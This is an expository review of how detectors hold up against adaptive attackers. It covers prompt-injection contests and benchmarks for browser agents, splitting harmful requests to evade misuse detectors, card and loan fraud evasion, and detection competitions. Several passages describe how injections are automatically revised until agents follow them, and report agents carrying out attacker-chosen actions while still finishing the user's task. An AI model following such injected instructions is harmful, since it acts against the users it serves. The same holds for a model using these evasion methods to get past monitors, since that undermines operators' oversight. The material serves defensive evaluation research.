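The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new ones. They later ran the same version of the text classifier on attacks from both phases. Its detection rate at a threshold of 0.99 fell from 60% in the first phase to 42% in the second. Since the classifier had not changed, the attacks must have become harder for it to detect. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, so its miss rate rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%.

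By contrast, TaskTracker with Phi-4 as its language model caught 88% of the first-phase attacks and 99.8% of the second-phase ones. Attacks that are harder for one type of detector to catch can evidently be easier for another, which is a reason to combine detectors that work differently.

No one in the second phase succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is evidence that adaptive attackers are not certain to win, though they had only five weeks. The result is hard to attribute to any one defence because the organisers had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, given the assistant stricter instructions and cleaned up incoming text, all at the same time. They had also dropped the two settings in which the assistant searched the mailbox.

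A static result also depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks on Meta SecAlign, a language model whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks in older test sets, which mostly follow a few templates. Against GPT-5, they succeeded 23% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% for attacks in older tests of agents. No one had revised these attacks against either model, so a developer could find a much higher success rate by replacing template attacks with ones people had written for a contest, without running an adaptive attack.

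### Injections found on the web

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections already on websites rather than ones written for a contest prize. The researchers collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three AI models each voted twice on every page, and the researchers kept pages that got at least four of the six votes for containing an injection. They left the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy.

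The finished set, published in October 2026, has 38,675 pages with injections, each paired with a clean copy. Of the injections, 32,187 came from live websites and the rest from an earlier test set.

These live-site injections are circulating samples, but the researchers found them partly with a detector. They considered a page only if the agent's existing classifier had flagged it or if it matched one of 25 text patterns. The set therefore omits any injection that both methods missed or that the voting models failed to recognise. In the finished set, 96% of the injections are explicitly worded, which may reflect how most injections are written or only that explicit ones are easier to notice. GPT-5.5 was also one of the voting models, which may have raised its score when the researchers later tested it as a detector.

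Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs, fixed its thresholds, and then tested it on the other 9,175. It detected about 98% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% when it read the pages' HTML code, and about 94% with a false-alarm rate of 7.4% when it read them as Markdown, a simpler text format. These detection rates are inferred from its published accuracy and false-alarm rates. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97% of injections in HTML with a false-alarm rate of 14%.

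A model's score as a detector is a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. Researchers gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once to use while carrying out a task. They counted even partial compliance with an injection as following it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged that page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. A flag protects the user only if something acts on it, such as software that withholds the page from the agent.

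A fixed collection also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections from live sites by technique, position on the page and goal, and found 614 combinations. Of these, 133 first appeared in 2026, so a list compiled at the end of 2025 would contain none of those 133.

### The same injections after revision

Chen and colleagues measured what revision adds by attacking seven agents in a closed test environment, using 1,024 tasks from the set and a procedure they called BrowseSafe-Adapt. The first attempt on each task used the original injection. If it failed, an automatic check listed the parts of the attacker's goal still unmet, an AI critic analyzed the agent's actions, and another AI model revised the injection. The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position but nothing else on the page. Each search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

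| Agent | Success with the original injection | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first in the static results, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 close behind. When attackers could revise their injections, Kimi K2 did worst, and Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked in the middle, did best by a wide margin. Small differences between agents in the static results carried little information because the original injections rarely succeeded. They worked on 5 tasks (0.5%) against GPT-5.5 and 21 (2.1%) against Sonnet 5.

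Changing the agent's answer was easier than making it take an action, such as sending a message or altering a file. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker only needed to change the answer, and in 8% of those that required an action.

These agents had no separate detector. The researchers then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page in Markdown. When BrowseSafe-Guard flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page had been blocked and continued the task. This is the closest available comparison between circulating samples and adaptive attacks on one detector, because the tasks, the agent and the detector stay the same.

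| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 16 | not reported | 69.6% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. But in 82.8% of tasks, the attacker found an injection within 64 attempts that passed the detector and achieved its goal, so the detector stopped every attempt in at most 17.2% of tasks. The gap between 94.5% and 17.2% doesn't strictly measure how much the test score overstated detection, because the first figure counts single injections and the second counts tasks with many attempts. The detection rate for individual revised attempts could be quite different. Still, an operator would be badly wrong to conclude from the 94.5% figure that a determined attacker would fail on most tasks.

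The first row also shows why a high detection rate can add less protection than it seems to. Without the detector, the agent ignored most of the original injections, and only 41 of the 1,024 attacks succeeded. With the detector, 14 still succeeded. Only about 2 would have if the detector had blocked effective and ineffective injections equally often, so the effective ones may have been harder to detect. Blocking a page can also help attackers whose goal is to disrupt the task. Over the whole experiment, 14 attacks succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page.

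The detector still raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each unsuccessful search as 64. An operator who can cut off an attacker after a few attempts would benefit more than one who cannot. The detector also blocked 6.9% of clean pages and reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

Users would be unlikely to report many of the successful attacks. With the detector in place, 194 attacks made the agent take an action the attacker wanted, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task. Someone who received the summary they asked for would have little reason to check whether the agent had also sent a message to a stranger.

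Real attackers may not do this well, because they would not normally know what a visitor will ask the agent to do, whereas BrowseSafe-Adapt fitted each injection to one known task and one agent. They also cannot watch other people's agents read an injection planted on a public page, though they could get similar feedback by running the same agent on their own account if the product is open to the public. BrowseSafe-Adapt attacked 284 of the tasks successfully on all seven agents, but it ran a separate search for each agent, so this does not show that a single injection would work on all of them.

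The results after 64 attempts are therefore most relevant to a targeted attack, for example on a company whose agent performs the same task every day. For injections placed on a website to target any agent that visits, the results with the original text are probably a better guide to current conditions. Those results may still be too favourable, because the set leaves out injections that escaped the original screening.

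### Defences that did well on fixed lists

Other detectors also do worse when attackers revise their attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptive attacks can defeat many defences that hold up against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared several types of defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

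The study used five kinds of fixed attack and six automatic methods that revise an injection based on the agent's responses. One of the six, a genetic search, keeps the most promising injections and produces variations on them. It could run the agent 200 times on each case and had access to everything the agent did. Three others could make between 80 and 260 queries per case.

The table gives results for an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that check outside material before the agent uses it. MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a hidden second run. MetaSecAlign is a version of the model with extra training to ignore instructions in outside material. "Highest" is the success rate of the attack that worked best against each defence.

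| Defence | Fixed attacks, highest | Revised attacks, highest | Fixed attacks, average | Revised attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

The most striking result, the rise in attack success against PIGuard from 5.7% to 50%, does not isolate the effect of revision. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Because the adaptive methods were expensive, they ran those on only 40 cases, chosen because a fixed attack had already worked on the undefended agent. The 5.7% is 24 successes out of 420. If all 24 were among the 40 vulnerable cases, the fixed attack would have succeeded in 60% of them. That is unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

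Comparing defences on the same cases is safer. On the 420 cases, the PIGuard filter cut the average success of fixed attacks from 33% to 3%. On the 40 vulnerable cases, it made no measurable difference to the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 32% of the time without a defence and 34% with PIGuard. Results were similar for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. PIGuard cut the average success of fixed attacks from 13.5% to 2.5%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 14% of the time without it and 19% with it.

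MetaSecAlign and PIGuard had almost the same score on fixed attacks, but revised attacks succeeded only about a third as often against MetaSecAlign. A buyer could not have told from the fixed-attack scores which one would hold up better.

He and colleagues argue that most defences fail because they look for text or behaviour that resembles known injections. An attacker can change these without changing the goal. Their defence, RETA, trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. None of the six attack methods succeeded against it in more than 3 of the 40 cases. With so few cases, the true success rate of the best method could be as high as about 20%.

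The adaptive attacks may also have been weak. At least one fixed attack had succeeded in each of the 40 cases when the agent had no defence, but the best adaptive method succeeded in only 23 of them against the same undefended agent. A more capable attacker might succeed against MetaSecAlign and RETA considerably more often than these attacks did.

### When the user is the attacker

In all these tests, the agent's user is the victim. But some users misuse AI systems themselves, and an operator may run a detector on their requests. Tests of such detectors often use separate requests, each labeled harmful or innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that this approach misses harm spread over several requests. Their example is people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Help with a cover letter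 or an interview question is an ordinary request, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone considers the requests together and who is making them.

A test made of single requests cannot properly represent a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests. If the testers label each request by its content, they will label all of them innocent, and a detector that lets them through will get a perfect score. If they label the requests harmful because of the person's overall aim, the detector has to separate them from innocent requests that may have exactly the same wording. It cannot do that at any threshold without information that the test leaves out.

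Brown and colleagues tested how well a detector catches harmful questions about biology and computer security when they are disguised or split across several prompts. They treated prompts as harmful if they came from questions that leading AI models refuse to answer, and as innocent if they came from questions that the models readily answer. They first judged each prompt alone with Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open detector. Its AUC was 0.71 when a prompt contained the whole question in disguised form, and 0.60 when the question was split across several prompts. Further training on examples of the same kinds raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, so split questions remained harder to detect.

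The researchers then judged simulated users by their history. Each user had between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. The system picked out up to 30 that looked most suspicious and passed them together to a language model, which decided whether the user was harmful. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama-Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the lower figures are for ranking prompts and the higher ones are for ranking users, but it suggests that a history helps mainly when the model can connect the requests to one another.

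Even the better system produced many more false alarms when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history. The system also depends on the operator linking all of a person's requests. Someone with several accounts leaves a short history on each, and extra accounts can be very cheap. Real users may also be harder to judge than simulated ones, since an innocent security researcher or biology student can have a history full of prompts that look suspicious.

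When a detector judges users instead of requests, success also depends on timing. Brown and colleagues consider the defence successful if it flags a person before they complete the harmful task. An AUC does not measure how often this happens, because a detector could rank every harmful user above every innocent one and still flag the harmful users too late.

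## Payment and loan fraud: changes a fraudster can make

A fraudster usually has less freedom than an attacker who can rewrite every word of an injection on a web page, because a bank's detector reads a row of fields instead of free text. For a card payment, the row might hold the amount, the time, the merchant, the card's issuing country and the number of payments on the card in the past day. Many detectors add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. One tree might raise the score if the amount is over £500 and the delivery address is new, and another might lower it if the customer has used the shop before. The bank blocks or reviews the payment if the total passes a threshold.

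Anyone who tests evasion on payment or loan data has to decide which fields the fraudster can change and whether the altered row could occur in practice. Ignoring these limits can make a detector look much weaker than it is. The detector can also look much stronger than it is if the limits are applied at the wrong point in the test.

### Fields that a fraudster controls

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the fields of a card payment by what a thief can do with them. The thief chooses the amount. They may know fixed details of the card but can't change them. They normally can't see the spending history of the card's owner or the history of the shop's payment terminal, which the bank uses to calculate many of its fields. A loan applicant states an income, purpose, amount and term, while the lender gets the credit record from a bureau and computes its own risk scores.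 Fraudsters can sometimes change information that is normally outside their control, for instance by forging an identity document.

Some fields also have to agree with each other. If someone borrows an amount L at a monthly interest rate r for t months, the monthly instalment is

L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack changes only the instalment, to 300, the record is invalid because the instalment no longer matches the other terms. If the attack also lowers the loan to about 9,032, the record is valid again, but the borrower receives about 968 less. That loss is part of the cost of evading detection.

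### Attacks with and without limits

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, published in August, measured how much these limits matter. They used four public datasets, including online payments (known as IEEE-CIS) and loans from the US lender Lending Club. In the main test, the detector was a small neural network, and the attacker knew its internal workings. The attack adjusted each record in ten steps, and no value could move by more than 0.1 on a standardised scale, which for a numerical field is a tenth of its standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues ran it in four ways:

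- With no further limits, the attack could change any field, even if the record became impossible.
- With filtering, they took the same altered records and discarded those that broke a rule.
- With rules enforced, they repaired each record after every step. For loans, they recalculated the instalment. For payments, they restored a single card type wherever the attack had produced a card that was part Visa and part Mastercard.
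- With rules and realistic access, they also froze every field that the fraudster could not change.

The table shows PR-AUC and the number of valid successes, which are altered records that break no rule and change the detector's decision. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Attack on the neural network | PR-AUC, loans | Valid successes, loans | PR-AUC, payments | Valid successes, payments |
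|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| No further limits | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Rules enforced | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Rules and realistic access | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, filtering out invalid records hid a serious weakness in the detector. The unlimited attack changed thousands of decisions, but nearly all the altered records broke a rule, so the filter removed them and the detector seemed almost unaffected. When the attack recalculated the instalment as it made changes, it easily found valid ones. A real applicant would have no trouble meeting the instalment rule, since the lender calculates the instalment.

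Taking fields away from the attacker raised the number of valid changed decisions from 2,071 to 2,832, although the total, valid or not, was about 2,830 both times. When the attack could change every field, many of its successes probably came from records that broke some other rule, such as one showing more open credit accounts than accounts in total. A borrower cannot edit those fields, so freezing them also prevented that kind of error.

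On the payment data, the unlimited attack exaggerated the weakness. It cut PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075 without producing a single valid record. With rules and realistic access, PR-AUC was 0.412, so nearly all of the apparent damage had come from changes that no fraudster could make. The detector evidently relied mostly on fields outside the fraudster's control. (The 0.079 in the row above still includes impossible records, because only 45% were valid after the repairs.)

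Each shortcut was therefore roughly right on one dataset and badly wrong on the other. The filtered figure for payments was close to the realistic one only by coincidence. No altered record passed the filter, and the reported 0.433 is exactly the score on clean records, presumably because the program scored the original records instead.

The result also depends on the detector. Zeng and colleagues tested an ensemble that averages the neural network's score with those of a tree-based model and a simpler statistical model. With rules and realistic access, its PR-AUC on the payment data was 0.030, slightly worse than the 0.035 expected from guessing. The 0.412 therefore does not show that realistic limits protect fraud detectors in general. The researchers do not explain why the ensemble did so much worse.

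The test method can change which detector looks best. In a separate attack that did not require knowledge of a detector's internal workings, and with no limits on the attack, the neural network ranked first of three on the payment data and the tree-based model ranked last. After filtering, the order reversed. Neither ranking is a safe guide for a buyer, since the filtered one mostly reflects performance on unaltered records. The researchers did not run the attack with realistic limits on the tree-based model by itself, though that type is the closest to what many banks use.

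On the loan data, training the neural network on altered records raised its PR-AUC under the realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316, close to its score before the attack. Clipping extreme values before scoring made no difference on this data, because the attack's changes are so small that they rarely make a value extreme.

### What FraudBench leaves out

The loan results concern default, and most people who default are not fraudsters. The detector was also weak to begin with, since one loan in five defaulted and guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.20. A score of 0.105 is about the lowest possible at that default rate, and it means the detector ranked nearly every defaulter as safer than nearly every borrower who repaid.

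A valid success is also not always an evasion, because the count includes any changed decision. It can include good borrowers whom the detector newly flagged as well as bad borrowers whom it newly passed, and only the second kind of change would help a dishonest applicant. None of the published figures is a detection rate at a stated threshold, so they can't be used to calculate how much test scores overstate detection.

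To save computing time, the researchers drew 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample, with three random seeds. In one of the other datasets, only 0.17% of card payments were fraudulent, so the test portion would have held about ten frauds, and the results varied widely between runs.

The budget's largest omission is the money and effort a change takes. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation might be trivial in one field and difficult or expensive in another, and a thief who gets a payment through by making it smaller also steals less. The budget can also be too tight. As described, it lets a category move only a tenth of the way towards another option, so the repair step would always restore the original, even though a real fraudster can choose a different kind of purchase.

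Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, give implausible records less weight instead of discarding them. Their tool, AURORA, lowers an altered record's weight the further it lies from the original, beyond a margin set from the data, and adds a penalty for impossible categories. This keeps records that would otherwise be lost, but a bank's software would reject an impossible record outright. The method also doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by following the rules from the start. The case study is on network intrusion, so its results don't transfer directly to fraud.

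### An attacker who learns from declined payments

In FraudBench's main attack, the fraudster knows the detector's internal workings. Lunghi and colleagues simulate a thief who knows much less, starting with no data and learning by trial. In each round, the thief receives a different card, sees whatever fixed details are available, chooses the remaining fields and submits the payment, which the detector accepts or blocks. A learning program then makes choices like the accepted ones more likely in later rounds.

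Card thieves can't practice first, because every attempt is a real theft and they may lose a card. Their payments also don't have to look normal to a person, because investigators see only the few that the detector scores as most suspicious.

The researchers tried this on simulated card payments against a random forest (a tree-based model) and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected extreme values. The two models detected 82% and 81% of ordinary simulated fraud. The table shows the attacker's average success rate, counted from the first attempt.

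| Fields the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| All | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Payment details only, histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Payment details only, histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The rows with hidden histories are more realistic. In those rows, the random forest still caught 72% of attempts on average, about 10 points below its rate on ordinary fraud, while the neural network caught 3%, a drop of 78 points. The two models caught ordinary fraud at nearly the same rate, so a static test would have given a bank no reason to prefer either.

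Because the figures are running averages, they understate how well the attacker did by the end. When the attacker controlled every field, it succeeded against the random forest in about 88% of the last 3,000 attempts. With the histories hidden, the rate was only about 29%, so more practice would probably not have helped much.

Copying genuine customers was a weaker strategy when the histories were hidden. An attacker who drew payment details from a statistical model of genuine payments succeeded at most 26% of the time against the random forest and 33% against the neural network. The researchers also used real European card payments from 2013, but the published dataset's fields are anonymised, so they chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. Those results are therefore weak evidence of what access a real thief would have.

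The simulation favors the detector in some ways. The researchers used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, and the random forest's precision on that mix implies it would block about 4% of genuine payments. A bank would probably need a higher threshold, which would let more fraud through.

In other ways the test favours the attacker, because the detector never changes during the 4,000 attempts and the price of stolen cards is left out. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from about 2018 on fraud at the payment company Stripe, put that price at $5 to $20 per card number. Against the random forest with hidden histories, the attacker would lose about 2,900 cards in 4,000 attempts, worth roughly $14,000 to $58,000. A large criminal group might accept that loss if the successful payments were big enough, but a small-time thief could not afford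 it.

### How fraud changes after banks add controls

Evidence from companies suggests that real fraudsters learn in something like this way. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon. The paper reports that fraudsters "poke" around for holes and that fraud patterns can gather just below the boundary at which the company investigates an order. The system therefore gives extra weight to recent cases near the boundary when it updates. The paper does not report how many frauds gather there.

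Their boundary depends on the value of the order as well as its score. The company should investigate when the expected loss from passing an order exceeds the expected cost of checking it. Let v be the order's value, m the profit margin, d the share of the value lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. The highest score at which an order should pass is then

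(vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f).

Suppose a company's margin is 10%, a fraudulent order loses it 90% of the order's value, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $20. The company should then approve a $500 order only if its score is below 0.14, but a $50 order if its score is below 0.43. A fraudster whose orders score 0.3 would fail with the large order and succeed with the small one. This policy is sensible for the company, since small frauds aren't worth the cost of checking, but it gives fraudsters a reason to steal in smaller amounts.

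British card fraud has shifted towards smaller losses per case. UK Finance, which collects data from banks and card companies, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that cases in which criminals used stolen card details to buy something remotely rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025. The total loss hardly changed, from £432 million to £424 million, so the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits stronger authentication, such as one-time passcodes, with reducing the average loss, and reports that criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes. The consumer group Which? suggested in June 2026 that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to avoid banks' defences.

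These figures don't prove that detection caused the change. The average fell gradually, to £218 by 2019 and £170 by 2021, so the fall is hard to tie to any one control, and people may also have started making more small purchases online. Whatever the cause, a detector tested on fraud records from 2016 would be tested on thefts that are, on average, much larger than those a bank sees now.

Fraudsters can also get the customer to make the payment. The device, location and passcode may then be genuine, so the fields that a thief normally can't control make the payment look legitimate. UK Finance divides these scams by whether the victim is paying the person they think they are. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, fell from more than half of losses from these scams in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Banks can catch some of them by checking the payee's name.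 Losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, in which the fraudster's account is the one the victim means to pay, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Name checks do little to stop these, and UK Finance says victims who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings.

Payment companies describe similar shifts in card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to find out which still work. Shopify says attackers dropped easily detected brute-force methods as payment networks improved their models, though this claim comes from a page promoting a Shopify product.

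Language examinations provide a clearer record of decline after each new release. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) reports that the share of answers flagged as memorised templates jumped with each new version of the detector and then fell until the next one. The developers thought test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up, and later found new templates online. The fall in flags alone could also mean that the detector had deterred test takers from using templates.

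When a company changes one fraud detector, the mix of fraud reaching another can change, even if nobody has learned to evade that second detector. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) gives the example of a shop that screens customers at login and again at payment. A better login detector removes some fraudsters before they reach payment. If it removes the ones who are easy to catch, the payment detector's detection rate will drop even though the shop is catching more fraud overall.

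### A burst before the labels arrive

A fraudster knows within seconds whether a payment went through, but the bank may not learn for weeks that the payment was fraudulent, because it often depends on the cardholder to notice and complain. Manapat said disputes could take from a week to two months. Stripe left about 60 days for disputes to arrive, so a detector it launched at the end of December had last been tested on payments from October.

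Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, tested fraud detectors on nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with 813 confirmed frauds among 16,140 transactions. In week eight, a single coordinated attack of low-value payments accounted for 206 of the frauds, a quarter of the nine-week total. A tree-based detector trained once and a version retrained periodically both missed much of the attack, because both had last been trained before it. Retraining raised the detection rate on the attack by only 9 percentage points.

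A detector built on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each payment with the customer's recent ones. Without having seen labelled examples of the attack, it had a detection rate on the burst 38 points above that of the detector trained once, but 16 points below it on a separate group of 55 high-value frauds. The full SR-Fraud system, which adds rules learned from earlier mistakes once their outcomes are known, beat the detector trained once by 42 points on the burst and 11 on the high-value group. The paper omits the actual rates because of Coinbase's policy, so these differences don't show what share of the burst any detector caught.

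The order of the records affects the test score as much as the detector does. If Tan and colleagues had shuffled the nine weeks of records and trained on a random 80%, about 165 of the 206 burst payments would have been in the training data. The detector would have learned the attack from labelled examples and then been tested on the remaining 41. FraudBench splits its records at random in this way, so even its scores on clean records may overstate how well a detector would catch new fraud at a bank.

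Updating a detector faster gives fraudsters less time to exploit a change in their methods. After a surge of card testing, Stripe cut the time it took to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to an hour or less. But faster updates don't make cardholders complain sooner, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that regulated firms also have to check a new model before they deploy it. Monitoring the data for unusual changes is an imperfect substitute for waiting for complaints, since some changes are harmless and a careful fraudster keeps payments looking normal.

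### Outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes stay unknown however long the bank waits. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), a paper from Mastercard, gives an invented example with 10,000 fraudulent payments. The detector declines 4,000, so nobody confirms that they were fraud. Of the other 6,000, cardholders or banks never report 2,000, and they report another 1,500 too late for the next round of training. That leaves 2,500 reported in time, of which about 200 carry the wrong label.

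The true detection rate in this example is 40%. Suppose the bank correctly assumes that all 4,000 declined payments were fraudulent. If it counts only the 2,500 misses it knows about, it gets a detection rate of 62%. Late reports bring the figure down to 50%, but it stays above the true rate because some frauds are never reported. Dhama adds that a fraudster could concentrate on the kinds of payment for which reports arrive slowest.

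Blocked payments can also make a new detector look worse even without evasion. Manapat described retraining a model with the same method a year after launch and getting much poorer results. The old model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new one had few examples of the fraud that was easiest to recognise. Manapat said that fraudsters do adapt, but that adaptation, which people often blame in such cases, was not the reason for such a large drop. A fall in test scores after a detector goes into use is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless the company has allowed for the payments it blocked.

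Manapat's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments that would otherwise be blocked and see what happened. In the talk's invented example, a detector scores 100,000 payments above the threshold, and the company lets 5,000 of them through. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the company can estimate that about 80,000 of the 100,000 were. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, the detection rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. This method lets some real fraud through, so Manapat suggested letting through more payments near the threshold, where the classification is least certain, and very few with the highest scores.

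The same method would work well in Dhama's example. If the bank let through 5% of the 4,000 frauds it would have declined, it would expect about 83 timely reports from those 200 payments, which scales up to about 1,670 for all 4,000. Dividing 1,670 by the sum of 1,670 and the 2,500 reported misses gives the correct rate of 40%, because late and missing reports shrink both numbers by the same proportion. The method fails if evasion makes the missed frauds harder to notice. A thief who gets past the detector with many small payments may also escape the cardholder's notice, and the bank's estimate would then be too high.

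## Detection competitions and their hidden test sets

Developers who test their own detector usually choose the test cases, and they may have looked at those cases while building it. In a competition, the organisers collect the cases, keep some hidden from the teams and run every detector on those under the same conditions, so the scores are harder to inflate. But organisers rarely have enough real misuse to test on, and they make most of the forgeries themselves.

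### How a competition runs

Most competitions go through the same stages:

1. The organisers release training data with the correct answers. If every team has to use the same data, a better score points to a better method, not a larger private collection.
2. Teams submit entries and get a public score back, which helps them find mistakes.
3. The organisers rank the detectors on a hidden test set, so that teams can't memorise its answers.
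4. Before awarding prizes, some organisers rerun the winning code. This catches teams that labelled test items by hand.

Even when nobody cheats, a team's best public score tends to rise above its detector's true accuracy as the team tries more versions. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% and the public score comes from 400 items, so that chance typically moves the score by about 2 points. If the team tries 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best will score about 85%. That version will score about 80% on a hidden test. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

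D'elia reports in *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* that the 2026 contest on forged identity documents drew over 4,100 submissions from 266 teams, or about 15 per team. The rules in Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* (2026) account for repeated submissions by basing public scores on a validation subset and the final ranking on separate data.

Organisers differ in how closely they guard the hidden set. PAN, a series of contests on analysing texts, runs each team's program on PAN's own system with no outside connection. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) also forbids detectors from using one test text to judge another. Some PAN tasks release the test data only after the conference, according to PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026). FREUID published its test images and collected the teams' predictions, so the later check on the code matters more. Microblink's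 *Reproducibility package* (2026) required each prize contender to supply a working copy of its program that could run without a network.

A team can also learn from a hidden set without seeing it. DeepID's *The Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* promised to update scores on its private images daily. In the *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025), each of the 74 submissions received a score on the whole hidden set, which had also been used the year before. Teams could keep whichever version scored best without seeing any of the images. An attacker who gets a detector's responses has the same kind of advantage.

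### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran the best-known early contest, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, from December 2019 to spring 2020. More than 2,000 people submitted over 35,000 models for detecting face-swapped video. Most of the data was video of paid actors and fakes made from that video. The public score used 4,000 such clips, while the hidden test used 10,000 clips, about half of them from the internet.

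In the results Facebook announced in June 2020, the best model on the public clips had an accuracy of 82.56%. Selim Seferbekov's model won on the hidden clips with an accuracy of 65.18%, where guessing would give about 50%. His model had ranked fourth on the public clips, so its own accuracy probably fell by a little under 17 points. The hidden clips differed from the training data in several ways at once, but nobody had revised them to evade the competing detectors, so the fall mostly reflects ordinary differences in the data rather than evasion.

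NTIRE, a long-running series of image-processing contests, has set a similar task for AI-generated pictures that have gone through ordinary changes (cropping, resizing, compression or blurring).

### Invented cards and real documents

Banks often let people open an account by photographing an identity document. Someone can cheat by submitting an image file with an altered face, name or date. The DeepID contest, held in 2025 by the Swiss research institute Idiap and the verification company PXL Vision, asked teams to detect such files.

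Publishing thousands of real identity documents would be illegal in most places, so the organisers made fictional ones. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes 362 cards in 13 designs and ten languages, with real faces from public collections and made-up personal details. The team printed the cards on plastic and captured each one with two phones and an office scanner. Competitors received 786 of these images as genuine examples, along with 1,572 forgeries made from them with face-swapping and text-replacement tools.

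The hidden test had two parts. One held more invented cards, and the other held 20,000 images of real documents, some genuine and some altered by the organisers. More than 100 people or groups registered, and 26 teams submitted working detectors. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, report the results as F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5. F1 combines precision (P) and the detection rate (D):

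F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either the detection rate or the precision does. The essay detector with a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 68% would have an F1 of 0.73. The final DeepID score weighted the invented cards at 0.3 and the real documents at 0.7.

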